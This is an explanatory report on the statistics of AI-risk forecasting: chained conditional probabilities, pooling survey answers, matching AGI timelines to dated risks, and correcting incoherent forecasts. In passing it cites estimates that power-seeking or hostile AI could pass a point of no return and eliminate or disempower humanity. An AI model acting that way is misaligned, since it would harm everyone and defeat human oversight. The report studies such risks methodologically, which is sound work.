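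To see whether the number of steps affects the answer, the report also tries a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and gets 4.6%. Strictly, this should be no lower than the six-step version's 5.1%, because the shorter argument drops the requirement for strong incentives and otherwise keeps everything that matters. A gap of half a percentage point matters little when the estimates are this rough. But the agreement isn't strong evidence that the number of steps makes no difference, since Carlsmith admits to having grown used to thinking in six steps before writing the shorter version.

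### Mixing different people's chains

Covariance also arises when an analyst combines several people's chains. It has a large effect in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay that Bates posted under the username Froolow for a 2022 contest on AI forecasting. The essay's headline estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, assuming that AGI is invented.

Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps and surveyed 42 people, mostly readers of forums that discuss AI risk. A simulation then created 5,000 forecasts. For each one, it picked a random respondent's answer to the first step, another random respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilisations.

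The essay and its comment thread contain several ways of combining the same survey:

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Mix people's answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Mix people's answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.65% |
| Keep each person's answers together, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Keep each person's answers together, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
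| Take the geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |

Mixing answers at random removes any connection between them, so the average of the artificial forecasts should be close to the product of the average answers. Bates calculated that product at a commenter's request and got 9.74%. Keeping each person's answers together gives 17.3%, which is the linear pool of the risks that people's answers imply. The gap between 17.3% and 9.65% is mostly a larger version of the panel's gap between 12% and 11%, although some missing answers also affect it. Six steps involve many covariances instead of one, and here their combined effect is large.

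One commenter gave an extreme example in which Aida assigns 10% to each of six steps and Bjorn assigns 99%. Aida's total risk is then one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, which average to 47%. Picking one of their two answers at random for each step gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the resulting forecasts contain several of Aida's low numbers. But Aida and Bjorn probably disagree because they have different views of the world, so if Bjorn turns out to be wrong about one step, that is a reason to trust Bjorn's other estimates less.

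Bates accepted that correlated answers were the method's main weakness and estimated that they might have lowered the result by about half. Bates considered an error of that size tolerable when the uncertainty covered a factor of ten or more.

The choice of average has an even larger effect. Using the geometric mean of odds lowers the artificial forecasts' estimate from 9.65% to 1.6%, and another commenter argued that 1.6% is the wrong number to act on. Suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. If you relied on the 9%, you would refuse a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, even though it would earn you $5 on average.

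The geometric mean of odds is a serious method for pooling real people's forecasts, and its defenders in the thread cited evidence that it has performed well. But most of the 5,000 artificial forecasts combine views that no single respondent held. The result also depends heavily on a few low answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step, the result rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

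Bates cared less about the headline estimate than about the spread of the artificial forecasts. About half of them were below 3%, and he concluded that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is that low. But the spread measures how much the respondents disagreed about each step, and treating it as the probability of living in a low-risk world requires a further argument. As a summary of what these 42 people believed, 17.3% is much easier to defend than 1.6%.

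### The multiple-stage objection

Some critics think long chains give probabilities that are too low even when one careful person supplies all the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but Trump's chance on prediction markets was 74%.

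Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. First, people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages, or they try to but do not change their minds enough. Someone who saw Trump win four stages would conclude that they had misjudged the electorate, but it is hard to feel that surprise in advance. Second, people overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so adding stages pushes the overall probability down. If the true chance of passing each of six stages is 90% and a cautious forecaster says 80%, the estimated chance of passing all six is 26% instead of 53%.

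One surprising nomination can't show that 2% was a bad forecast, since unlikely things sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a summary of the argument, concedes that a low initial probability may have been reasonable. The stronger evidence against the forecast is the 50% assigned to each of the last two stages, which looks too low for a candidate who had already won the first four.

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied that the probabilities were conditional, that one route was much more likely than any other, and that critics should collect more examples before calling the method a fallacy. A commenter added that the name doesn't distinguish the claim that people often make these mistakes from the claim that breaking a question into stages is itself a mistake. Another recalled that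 top forecasters at the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. But a third defended part of the criticism, arguing that Kaufman's estimates implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would improve the odds of almost every later step.

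Carlsmith discusses the same worries and answers that using few steps is also risky, because it can hide how many things must go wrong together. The objection still persuaded some readers. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* guessed that it was the main methodological reason for disagreeing with the 5%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who reviewed the report, multiplied out the six stages but said in a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that their real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product, partly because of the fallacy. It seems sensible to use a product this way, as a check on a direct judgment that needn't replace it.

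A similar problem arises in models where disaster requires every layer of protection to fail. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that connections between the layers make the risk higher than it first appears. If two layers each have a 50% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 25%. If the second fails 80% of the time when the first has failed, the chance is 40%.

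The bias can also inflate estimates. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that a person can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one occurs. If someone reluctant to give small numbers assigns each route 10% instead, the total becomes 65%. Rewriting an argument for catastrophe as a list of routes to it therefore doesn't remove the bias and may reverse it.

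### Does breaking up a question help?

Breaking a forecast into conditional parts changes people's answers. In an example from *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forecaster first gives an outcome a 10% probability, then estimates the chance of a related event and the chance of the outcome with and without that event. Together, these estimates imply a 13% probability for the outcome. The post treats the mismatch as useful information about what the forecaster had overlooked, but it doesn't test whether 13% is more accurate than 10%.

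Whether splitting a question improves accuracy depends partly on how the errors combine, which Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) analysed mathematically for random errors in probability judgments. Suppose the condition is known to have a 50% chance, and a forecaster judges the risk with and without it, making independent errors of the same typical size. The errors partly cancel, so the combined estimate has a typical error 29% smaller than that of either judgment. Errors don't cancel if the forecaster is too pessimistic in both cases.

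Errors build up more in long products. If each of six factors has an independent error of about 20% of its value, the product has an error of about 50%. Breaking up the question then helps only if a direct guess would have had a larger error, which is quite possible for a rare event.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) ran experiments in which people estimated numerical quantities, instead of probabilities, by multiplying estimates of their parts. Breaking up an estimate helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise, it often made answers worse. The risk of an AI catastrophe is uncertain, and some forecasters think it is extremely small. But people in such experiments estimate quantities that a researcher can look up, and they often know something about the parts. An expert asked for the fifth step of Carlsmith's argument has to imagine a world in which AI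 has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and may know no more about that world than about the final risk.

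## How is a risk conditional on AGI combined with a timeline?

Multiplying P(A) by P(D|A) accounts for whether AGI arrives by 2100, but not when. Someone who expects AGI around 2030 and someone who expects it around 2080 could both put P(A) at 0.85. If early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI, their overall risk estimates should differ, so the calculation needs a timeline, meaning a person's probabilities for when, if ever, AGI arrives.

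### Adding up the dates

AGI can arrive for the first time in only one period, so an analyst can apply the product rule to each period and add the results:

P(D by 2100) = sum over periods of P(AGI arrives in that period) × P(D by 2100 | AGI arrives in that period)

An invented respondent, separate from the example panel, shows how this works.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk by 2100 | Product |
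|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–35 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.1000 |
| 2036–60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0300 |
| 2061–2100 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| Not by 2100 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.1375 |

The risk by 2100 is 13.75%. Multiplying the unweighted average of the three risks, 13.3%, by the 0.85 chance of AGI gives 11.3%. This is too low because the average counts the last period as much as the first, although the respondent thinks AGI is far more likely to arrive in the first. The correct value of P(D|A) is 0.1375 / 0.85, or 16.2%.

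Even that figure is correct only for this timeline. If the respondent moves 0.20 of probability from the first period to the last, the sum falls to 9.75%. P(A) is still 0.85, so an analyst who kept the 16.2% would still get 13.75%.

The risk can depend on when AGI arrives for two reasons. Early arrival leaves less time to make AI safe. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander guesses that the chance of doom differs by 20 percentage points between a strong safety team with years to work and a mediocre one in a hurry. Early arrival also leaves more time for harm before the forecast's end date. AGI built in 2095 has only five years to cause a catastrophe by 2100, so its risk by that date may be low even if it is as dangerous in the long run as AGI built earlier.

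The total risk in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) covers catastrophes from any cause. If D does too, the "not by 2100" row also needs a risk estimate, which includes the risk of any catastrophe that prevents AGI from arriving.

### Forecasts with dated risks

In September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland asked forum readers to estimate the risk for different AGI arrival dates (elifland, 2022, *How does AI risk level vary based on timelines?*). Lifland knew of no earlier survey that had done this, and Lifland's own answer included a timeline. The forecasting site Metaculus later ran a similar question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on…* (2022), and the last column shows its forecasts from late 2025.

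| AGI arrives | Lifland's probability | Lifland's risk | Metaculus risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 50% |
| 2025–2030 | 8% | 60% | 50% |
| 2030–2040 | 28% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2060 | 25% | 50% | 16% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 15% (to 2099) |

Lifland multiplied the probability of AGI arriving at each date by the risk given arrival at that date, added the products and got 50.45%, which matched an initial guess of about 50%. The match is mildly reassuring but isn't independent evidence, because Lifland had started from the overall figure and chosen the risks for each date roughly.

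Metaculus asks about AGI's arrival date in a separate question, so its risks come without a matching timeline. Combining them with Lifland's 2022 timeline gives a total risk of about 22%. Timelines have shortened a lot since then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If someone now gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 20% chance of arriving in the 2030s, the total would rise from 50% to 59% with Lifland's 2022 risks, and from 22% to 46% with the Metaculus risks. A change of timeline affects the total much more when the estimated risk falls steeply for later arrival dates.

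This calculation makes the doubtful assumption that the news that shortened the timeline did not also change the risk at each date. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up AI research, which someone might also see as a reason to expect AGI's arrival to be more dangerous. A forecaster who revises a timeline should also reconsider the risks.

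### Filling in a timeline from one or two dates

Many people give only a date or two, such as the year by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. To get a full timeline, an analyst chooses a type of curve and finds the version that passes through those points.

One date is enough to determine a curve with one adjustable number, such as a constant yearly chance of arrival. Suppose that, at the start of 2026, a respondent gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2050. With a constant yearly chance, the probability that AGI has not arrived halves every 25 years, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2100 is 87.5%. But the curve also implies a 24% chance by the end of 2035, which the respondent may not believe.

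A second date allows a more flexible curve, though the curve can still be inaccurate beyond the stated dates. *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Curves fitted to the first two dates can be tested against the third. Counting from the start of 2026 to the end of each year, the first two dates are 2 and 9 years away. A lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, puts the 75% point in 2066. A Weibull curve, on which the yearly chance can steadily rise or fall, puts it in 2055. Both fit the first two dates exactly, but their 75% points are later than Alexander's by about two decades and one decade respectively.

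The tail of the timeline affects the total risk more when AGI that arrives late is riskier. The lognormal curve gives an 83% chance of AGI by 2100, and the Weibull gives 91%. The invented respondent assigns little risk to late arrivals, so the total risks are close, at 15.6% and 16.3%. If the respondent assigned a 25% risk to every arrival date, the totals would be 20.7% and 22.7%.

There are good reasons to expect a long tail. According to a reply on the blog of the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, computing power and human labor grow more slowly further into the future, which spreads the uncertainty over more years. Detailed models don't necessarily resolve this uncertainty. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the group's 33-parameter model because one parameter could move the arrival of an automated coder from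 2028 to 2049. (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder as AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.) If AGI followed soon after, that change would lower the invented respondent's risk from 25% to 10%. Asking each person for a third date, such as the 75% or 90% point, is an easy way to reduce the guesswork.

### When AGI may never come

The curves above all approach 100%, which misrepresents anyone who thinks AGI may be impossible or permanently banned. Giving "never" its own probability and fitting the curve to the rest fixes this. Suppose the respondent who gave even odds by 2050 also sees a 25% chance that AGI never arrives. The 50% by 2050 is then two-thirds of the remaining 75%. If AGI has a constant yearly chance of arriving within that 75%, the probability of AGI by 2100 is 72%, instead of the 87.5% given by the curve that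 approaches 100%.

For a risk by 2100, it makes no difference whether AGI arrives in 2150 or never, and the invented respondent's last row covers both. The distinction matters when the risk has no deadline. Lifland's 2022 probabilities add up to 100% with no row for "never", so any chance of it must be included in the 38% for "after 2060", which is assigned a 45% risk. If 10 of those 38 points were for "never", the total risk would fall from 50% to 46%.

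People who are certain that AGI will never come have no date to put into an average, and dropping them makes the group look too confident that it will come. If four people give an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and a fifth gives zero, the average is 64%, but leaving out the fifth raises it to 80%. Averaging probabilities at each date is therefore better than averaging dates. A median date also works if the analyst counts "never" as later than every date.

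### Matching the deadlines

An AGI timeline that runs to 2100 has to be combined with risks that have the same deadline. Some forecasts instead describe what happens after AGI, so the analyst has to work out how much of that would happen before 2100.

*My AI Opinions*, a recent example, combines a timeline with a delay between AGI and a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Alexander gives the delay a 25% chance of being under 3 years, a 50% chance of being under 10 and a 75% chance of being under 50. He sees a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass that point will want to eliminate humanity.

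Alexander doesn't combine these numbers into a risk by a particular year, but they put bounds on it. If AGI arrives by 2045 and the gap is under 50 years, AI passes the point of no return before 2100. Assuming the gap doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, the chance of this is at least 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. Multiplying by 20% gives a risk of at least 11% by 2100, and the risk can't be more than 20%. The same reasoning for 2050 gives a range of 6% to 14%. These are the chances of passing the point of no return with a hostile AI, and the killing could come later. The calculation also uses the same 20% for every arrival date, although Alexander thinks extra years of safety work could make a large difference.

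Two forecasts can also look contradictory because their deadlines differ. In late 2025, Metaculus users gave a 2% chance of yes to *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). The site's 50% risk of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives in 2025–29 is compatible with this, since such a catastrophe need not kill everyone and may take longer than five years.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes another Metaculus figure that is harder to reconcile, a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100. If AGI arrives by 2095, the five years after it end by 2100, so a 2% risk in those years fits with 0.3% overall only if the chance of AGI by 2095 is 15% or less. That is far below Alexander's 75% by 2045. The two forecasts may date from different times, but the post also gives reasons to distrust such questions.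 Forecasters have no incentive to do well on them, and some have joked about betting low because nobody will be around to score them if humanity dies out.

Mismatched deadlines can also affect a pooled estimate. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* combines a personal estimate of 42.22% with the median superforecaster's 0.88% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050, giving the superforecasters 60% of the weight. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 2.4%. Using the 2100 figure would raise the linear pool only from 17.4% to 18.3%, because the personal estimate dominates it, but would raise a logarithmic pool with the same weights from 4.9% to 8.7%. The two estimates also cover different events. The superforecasters estimated the chance of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, whereas the personal estimate uses a broader definition of doom that includes a stable dictatorship, which might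 kill fewer.

### Matching the definitions of AGI

The timeline and the risk must also refer to the same kind of AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that a timeline may refer to, including a particular capability, the point of no return and the death of everyone on Earth. Even definitions of AGI that sound alike can lead to dates that are years apart. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 estimated when AI could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. One of them would have given dates one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone.

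The total risk comes out too high if an early date for weaker AI is combined with a risk that assumes much stronger AI. Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans within a given time after HLMI, their term for machines that beat humans at every task. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. If HLMI arrives in 2070, the second answer implies a 60% chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2100. An analyst using an expert's risk estimate that is conditional on such AI should therefore multiply it by 0.6. Skipping this step would overstate the result by two-thirds.

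Some timelines are themselves conditional. The dates from Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A slowdown would delay AGI and might also make it safer, so the analyst should sum the risk separately for futures with and without a slowdown, then add the two totals, weighting each by the probability of its scenario.

### Keeping each person's dates and risks together

A group's average timeline and average dated risks can still give the wrong total, because people with early timelines may also be more worried. Among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to zero. It also doesn't show that any one leader thinks early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI,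 because some people may be more worried in general and also expect AGI sooner.

Even so, which dates are paired with which risks can matter a lot. The two invented people below have the same average answers as the respondent at the start of this section.

| AGI arrives | Early believer: probability | Early believer: risk | Late believer: probability | Late believer: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–35 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
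| 2036–60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 2061–2100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The early believer's total risk is 28.6% and the late believer's is 4.2%, which average to 16.4%. Combining the average timeline with the average risks gives 13.75%, which differs from 16.4% for the same reason that multiplying average answers failed in the previous section.

The leaders' correlation is much weaker than the perfect correlation in this two-person example, so the error in a real survey would probably be smaller. An analyst with the individual answers can avoid the error by calculating each person's total before averaging. The leaders' median date of 2033 and median risk of 25% are not enough for this, because they don't show which answers came from the same person.

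## How are incoherent answers moved to the nearest coherent estimates?

The coherent approximation principle (CAP) uses all the answers and finds the coherent probabilities closest to them. This avoids having to choose which answer to drop, a choice that would leave R4's P(D) at 0.04 or 0.10.

The examples here use only plain events and combinations such as "*p* and *q*", because a conditional probability, like the one in R4's contradiction, makes the closest point harder to find. Without its conditional answers, the example panel would need no correction, since its average P(A) of 0.733 and average P(D) of 0.057 are coherent together, and so are R4's own 0.80 and 0.10.

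### The rule

Osherson and Vardi's rule is to choose the coherent probabilities that minimise

sum over all answers of (new probability − stated probability)²

The sum includes every answer from every judge, and a skipped question adds nothing to it. An event that several judges assessed gets a single new probability. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* presents this as a practical advantage, because judges can assess only the events they feel comfortable with.

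Predd and colleagues give an example with three judges, one of whom is badly incoherent.

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | After CAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| *q* | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.183 |
| *p* and *q* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.267 | 0.183 |

Chris thinks *q* is impossible, yet gives a 60% chance that *p* and *q* both happen. Raising *q* to 0.60 or lowering the joint probability to 0 would remove the contradiction, but either would add 0.36 to the sum of squared changes. Moving both to 0.30 adds only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the coherent answers nearest to Chris's are 0.95 for *p*, 0.30 for *q* and 0.30 for the joint probability. They correspond to a 30% chance of both events, 65% of *p* alone and 5% of neither.

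Alice and Bob are coherent, but Chris's answers are extreme enough to make the panel's averages incoherent too. CAP moves the two conflicting averages to their midpoint, 0.183. (The paper prints averages of 0.67, 0.10 and 0.20 for this panel, but those belong to its other example.)

In the example from the first section, each judge is coherent but skips a question. Alice gives 0.75 for *p* and 0.20 for *q*, Bob gives 0.60 for *p* and 0.40 for both events, and Chris gives 0 for *q* and 0 for both. CAP leaves the average for *p* at 0.675 and changes the two conflicting averages, 0.10 for *q* and 0.20 for both events, to 0.15. They move equally because two judges answered each question. If 30 judges had answered about *q* and only 10 about both events, CAP would have changed both averages to 0.125, which is closer to the original average for *q* because more judges answered that question.

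When every judge is coherent and answers every question, the plain average is already coherent, so CAP does not change it. CAP therefore generalises the equally weighted linear pool.

### Why there is exactly one nearest point

Chris's three answers are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Someone who knew the future would give 1 to every event that happens and 0 to every event that doesn't, so their answers would be (1, 1, 1) if both events happen, (1, 0, 0) if only *p* does, (0, 1, 0) if only *q* does, and (0, 0, 0) if neither does. A joint distribution assigns a weight to each of these four outcomes, and the probabilities it implies are the weighted average of the four points. The coherent answers therefore fill a tetrahedron with those points as its corners. Hess and Levine (2024) draw this tetrahedron for warm and rainy weather in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*.

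Each face of the tetrahedron corresponds to a rule. The joint probability can't be negative, can't exceed P(*p*), can't exceed P(*q*), and can't be less than P(*p*) + P(*q*) − 1. Chris's point breaks only the third rule, and CAP moves it perpendicularly onto the face for that rule, which is called a projection.

Longer lists of events give shapes with more dimensions, but every such shape is closed (it includes its own faces and corners), so some coherent point is nearest. The shape is also convex (it has no dents), because mixing two joint distributions gives another joint distribution. So there can't be two nearest points, since the point midway between them would be coherent and nearer. CAP's accuracy guarantee also comes from convexity, because moving an incoherent point to the nearest point of a convex set brings it closer to every corner, including the one that turns out to be true.

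Squaring the changes matters because minimising the total absolute change, which Osherson and Vardi also considered, can produce ties, as Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*. For Chris, any shared value from 0 to 0.60 for *q* and the joint event would give the same total absolute change.

### Too many possible outcomes

Standard quadratic programming software can solve CAP for a small panel, but the number of possible outcomes doubles with each new yes-or-no event. Ten unrelated events have 1,024 joint outcomes, and 30 have more than a billion.

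No known method avoids this growth in every case, because CAP is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of difficult problems. Suppose a judge gives probability 1 to each of a long list of statements such as "*p* or not *q*" and "*q* or *r*". These answers are coherent only if all the statements can be true at once. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast. A program that solved CAP would also solve this problem, because the nearest coherent point is at distance zero exactly when the statements can all be true.

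Osherson and Vardi's program used simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes to a trial solution. It keeps changes that bring the solution closer to the judges' answers. It also accepts some that don't, especially early on, which makes it less likely to get stuck on a solution that small changes can't improve. The program was far faster than off-the-shelf tools but still took hours on a moderately sized panel.

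Predd and colleagues sped this up by enforcing coherence in small groups of related events. One group might contain an event and its opposite, and another might contain *p*, *q*, and "*p* and *q*". Each group has at most three events, so finding its nearest coherent answers takes a few lines of arithmetic. Correcting one group can make another group that shares an event with it incoherent, so the program cycles through the groups until the answers converge. This old technique, which John von Neumann studied, is called alternating projection.

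Their largest test used forecasts about ten stocks by 47 business students, who each assessed 34 events. The program processed all 1,598 forecasts in about 10 seconds on a 1 GHz computer. In all five data sets, the answers settled within ten rounds.

Working in small groups is faster, but answers can be coherent within every group and still contradict each other overall. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 50% chance on each of Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and a 0% chance of falling on any two of those days. The answers for any two days are coherent, since it could rain on exactly one of them. But if rain can fall on at most one of the three days, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 150%. Alternating projection with groups of three events would leave these answers unchanged. Full CAP would lower the chance of rain on each day to about 42% and raise the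 chance of rain on both days of each pair to about 8%.

Even if the final answers are coherent, they may not be the nearest ones, because a series of short moves can end in a different place from a single direct move. A variant called Dykstra's algorithm solves this second problem but not the first. An AI risk panel with a dozen yes-or-no events has at most 4,096 outcomes, so it has little reason to use the shortcut.

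### Small risks and the choice of distance

Minimizing squared distance can reduce small probabilities to zero. Jones (2011), in *Coherent Approximation of Distributed Expert Assessments*, gives the example of three mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, with stated probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. CAP subtracts 0.2 from each, leaving 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The first expert judged the outcome unlikely, but the adjusted estimate makes it impossible. Jones remarks that going from 20% to 0% seems a much bigger change of mind than going from 70% to 50%.

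This is a serious problem for a panel meant to estimate a small risk. The respondent below is invented, and their answers add up to 1.25.

| Outcome | Stated | Squared distance | Binary KL | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| AGI, no catastrophe | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| AGI and catastrophe | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Subtracting 0.083 from each probability would make the respondent's 5% estimate for catastrophe negative, so CAP sets that estimate to zero and subtracts the remainder from the other two.

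The last two columns use versions of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory. If *s* is the stated probability of an event and *x* the new one, the binary version is

x ln(x/s) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − s))

This is roughly how much more surprised, on average, someone who believes *s* should expect to be than someone who knows the true probability is *x*. It rises steeply near 0 and 1, so the small risk shrinks without vanishing. A simpler version, generalized KL, leaves out the surprise when the event doesn't happen. When the outcomes are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, minimising it just rescales the answers until they add up to one. Jones prefers the binary version because an expert who gives an event 20% has also given its opposite 80%, and rescaling ignores this.

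A weakness of both versions is that they can't move a stated probability of zero. Any increase from zero counts as an infinite distance, so the nearest coherent answers to Chris's 0.95, 0 and 0.60 are 0.95, 0 and 0. One careless zero from one judge would also set the whole panel's estimate to zero. An analyst could replace zeros with a small number, but it would be better to ask Chris about the zero, because the result depends on the number chosen. With binary KL, replacing Chris's 0 with 0.01 gives 0.11 for both *q* and the joint event, and replacing it with 0.001 gives 0.04 for both.

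### Correcting first or averaging first

With a panel, the analyst can correct each person's answers and then pool them, or pool the raw answers and then correct the result. Pettigrew proves that the order makes no difference if the analyst uses squared distance with the linear pool, or generalized KL divergence with the logarithmic pool.

In Pettigrew's flu example from the first section, Amira gives a pandemic 0.5 and no pandemic 0.1, while Benito gives 0.2 and 0.6. Squared distance adds the same amount to both of a person's answers, which raises Amira's probability of a pandemic to 0.7 and Benito's to 0.3. Rescaling gives 0.83 and 0.25. With equal weights, the pooled probability of a pandemic is as follows:

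| Pool | Distance | Correct first | Pool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Squared | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear | Generalized KL | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic | Squared | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Logarithmic | Generalized KL | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Squared distance and generalized KL both belong to a large family of distances, the additive Bregman divergences. Pettigrew proves that, up to a constant factor, squared distance is the only member of this family that makes both orders agree with a one-step correction such as CAP when the pool is linear, and generalized KL is the only one that does so when the pool is logarithmic. The logarithmic result depends on measuring KL from the coherent probabilities to the stated ones, because KL gives a different value in the other direction.

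Pettigrew wants the orders to agree because otherwise an analyst's decision might depend on an arbitrary choice between them. But there may be a good reason to prefer one order, and Pettigrew concedes that the choice could depend on why people were incoherent.

The proofs also apply only to mutually exclusive outcomes that together cover every possibility. For Alice, Bob and Chris, who assessed overlapping events, the order of averaging and correcting matters even with the matching pair. Averaging first gives 0.183 for both *q* and the joint event, which is also CAP's answer. Correcting Chris first gives 0.200 for *q* and 0.167 for the joint event. Correcting first seems more sensible here because only Chris made a mistake, and Alice's and Bob's answers can then go into the average unchanged.

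The squared-distance result can also fail when correction reduces a probability to zero, because its formula assumes that this doesn't happen. Suppose one person gives three exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Correcting before averaging gives the first outcome 0.40, while averaging before correcting gives it 0.33.

The logarithmic pair can give inconsistent results for overlapping events even when every expert is coherent. In Pettigrew's example, two experts estimate the chance that the next flu pandemic comes in 2019, in 2020, or in neither year, and also the chance that it comes in one of the two. Pooling the first three answers and adding the pooled chances for 2019 and 2020 gives 0.74 for "2019 or 2020". Finding the coherent probabilities nearest to all four answers gives 0.73, although the fourth answer added no information.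 The linear pool and squared distance give the same result either way, which Pettigrew counts in their favour.

### Scoring incoherence

Hess and Levine propose measuring how incoherent a set of beliefs is by its distance to the nearest coherent point, so a coherent set scores zero. They prove that this point is unique for a broad class of distances, including squared distance and binary KL, provided some coherent point is a finite distance away.

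The choice of distance again matters most for extreme probabilities. Suppose one person gives an event and its opposite 51.5% each, and another gives them 4% and 99%. Both pairs add up to 103%, so squared distance gives them the same score. Binary KL gives the first pair about 0.0009 and the second about 0.010. The larger score for the second pair seems right, since that person's answers imply chances of 4% and 1% for the same event.

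The second pair's score is about equal to the threshold of the consistency test for AI forecasters in the first section. The two scales match because, with logarithmic scoring, the distance to the nearest coherent point equals the profit a trader could guarantee.

The score can be misleading when computed for a whole panel at once, because it then includes disagreement between respondents. Two people who give the same event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5 may each be coherent, but their combined answers have a binary KL score of about 0.105. To measure each respondent's incoherence, the analyst has to score them separately.

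### When the best answer gets overruled

Suppose Chris had studied *q* for years and had excellent reasons to think it impossible, but answered the question about both events in a hurry. The right correction would be to lower the joint probability to 0. CAP instead raises the probability of *q* to 0.30, which discards most of what Chris knew. The nearest coherent point changes the numbers least, but it is not necessarily the most likely correction of the mistake.

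The usual reply is to give better-informed answers more weight in the sum. If Chris's answer about *q* has nine times the weight of his other answer, the two meet at 0.06 instead of 0.30. This requires a separate weight for each answer. A single weight for each person, as in Pettigrew's version of CAP, wouldn't help, because both conflicting answers come from Chris.

Hess and Levine describe a case in which such weights have a clear meaning. Each expert watches some independent trials of an event and reports how often it happened. The most likely coherent probabilities then minimise binary KL with *x* and *s* swapped, weighting each answer by its number of trials. If Chris had seen *q* happen in none of 900 trials, and had seen both events happen in 60 of another 100, this method would also give 0.06.

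Nobody has observed repeated trials of an AGI catastrophe, so weights for an AI risk panel would themselves be judgments. Jones treats weights as a measure of reputation and makes them equal when nothing is known about the experts. An analyst could also ask respondents how confident they are in each answer, or weight people by how coherent their answers are, but we would need data to tell whether either method makes the estimates more accurate.

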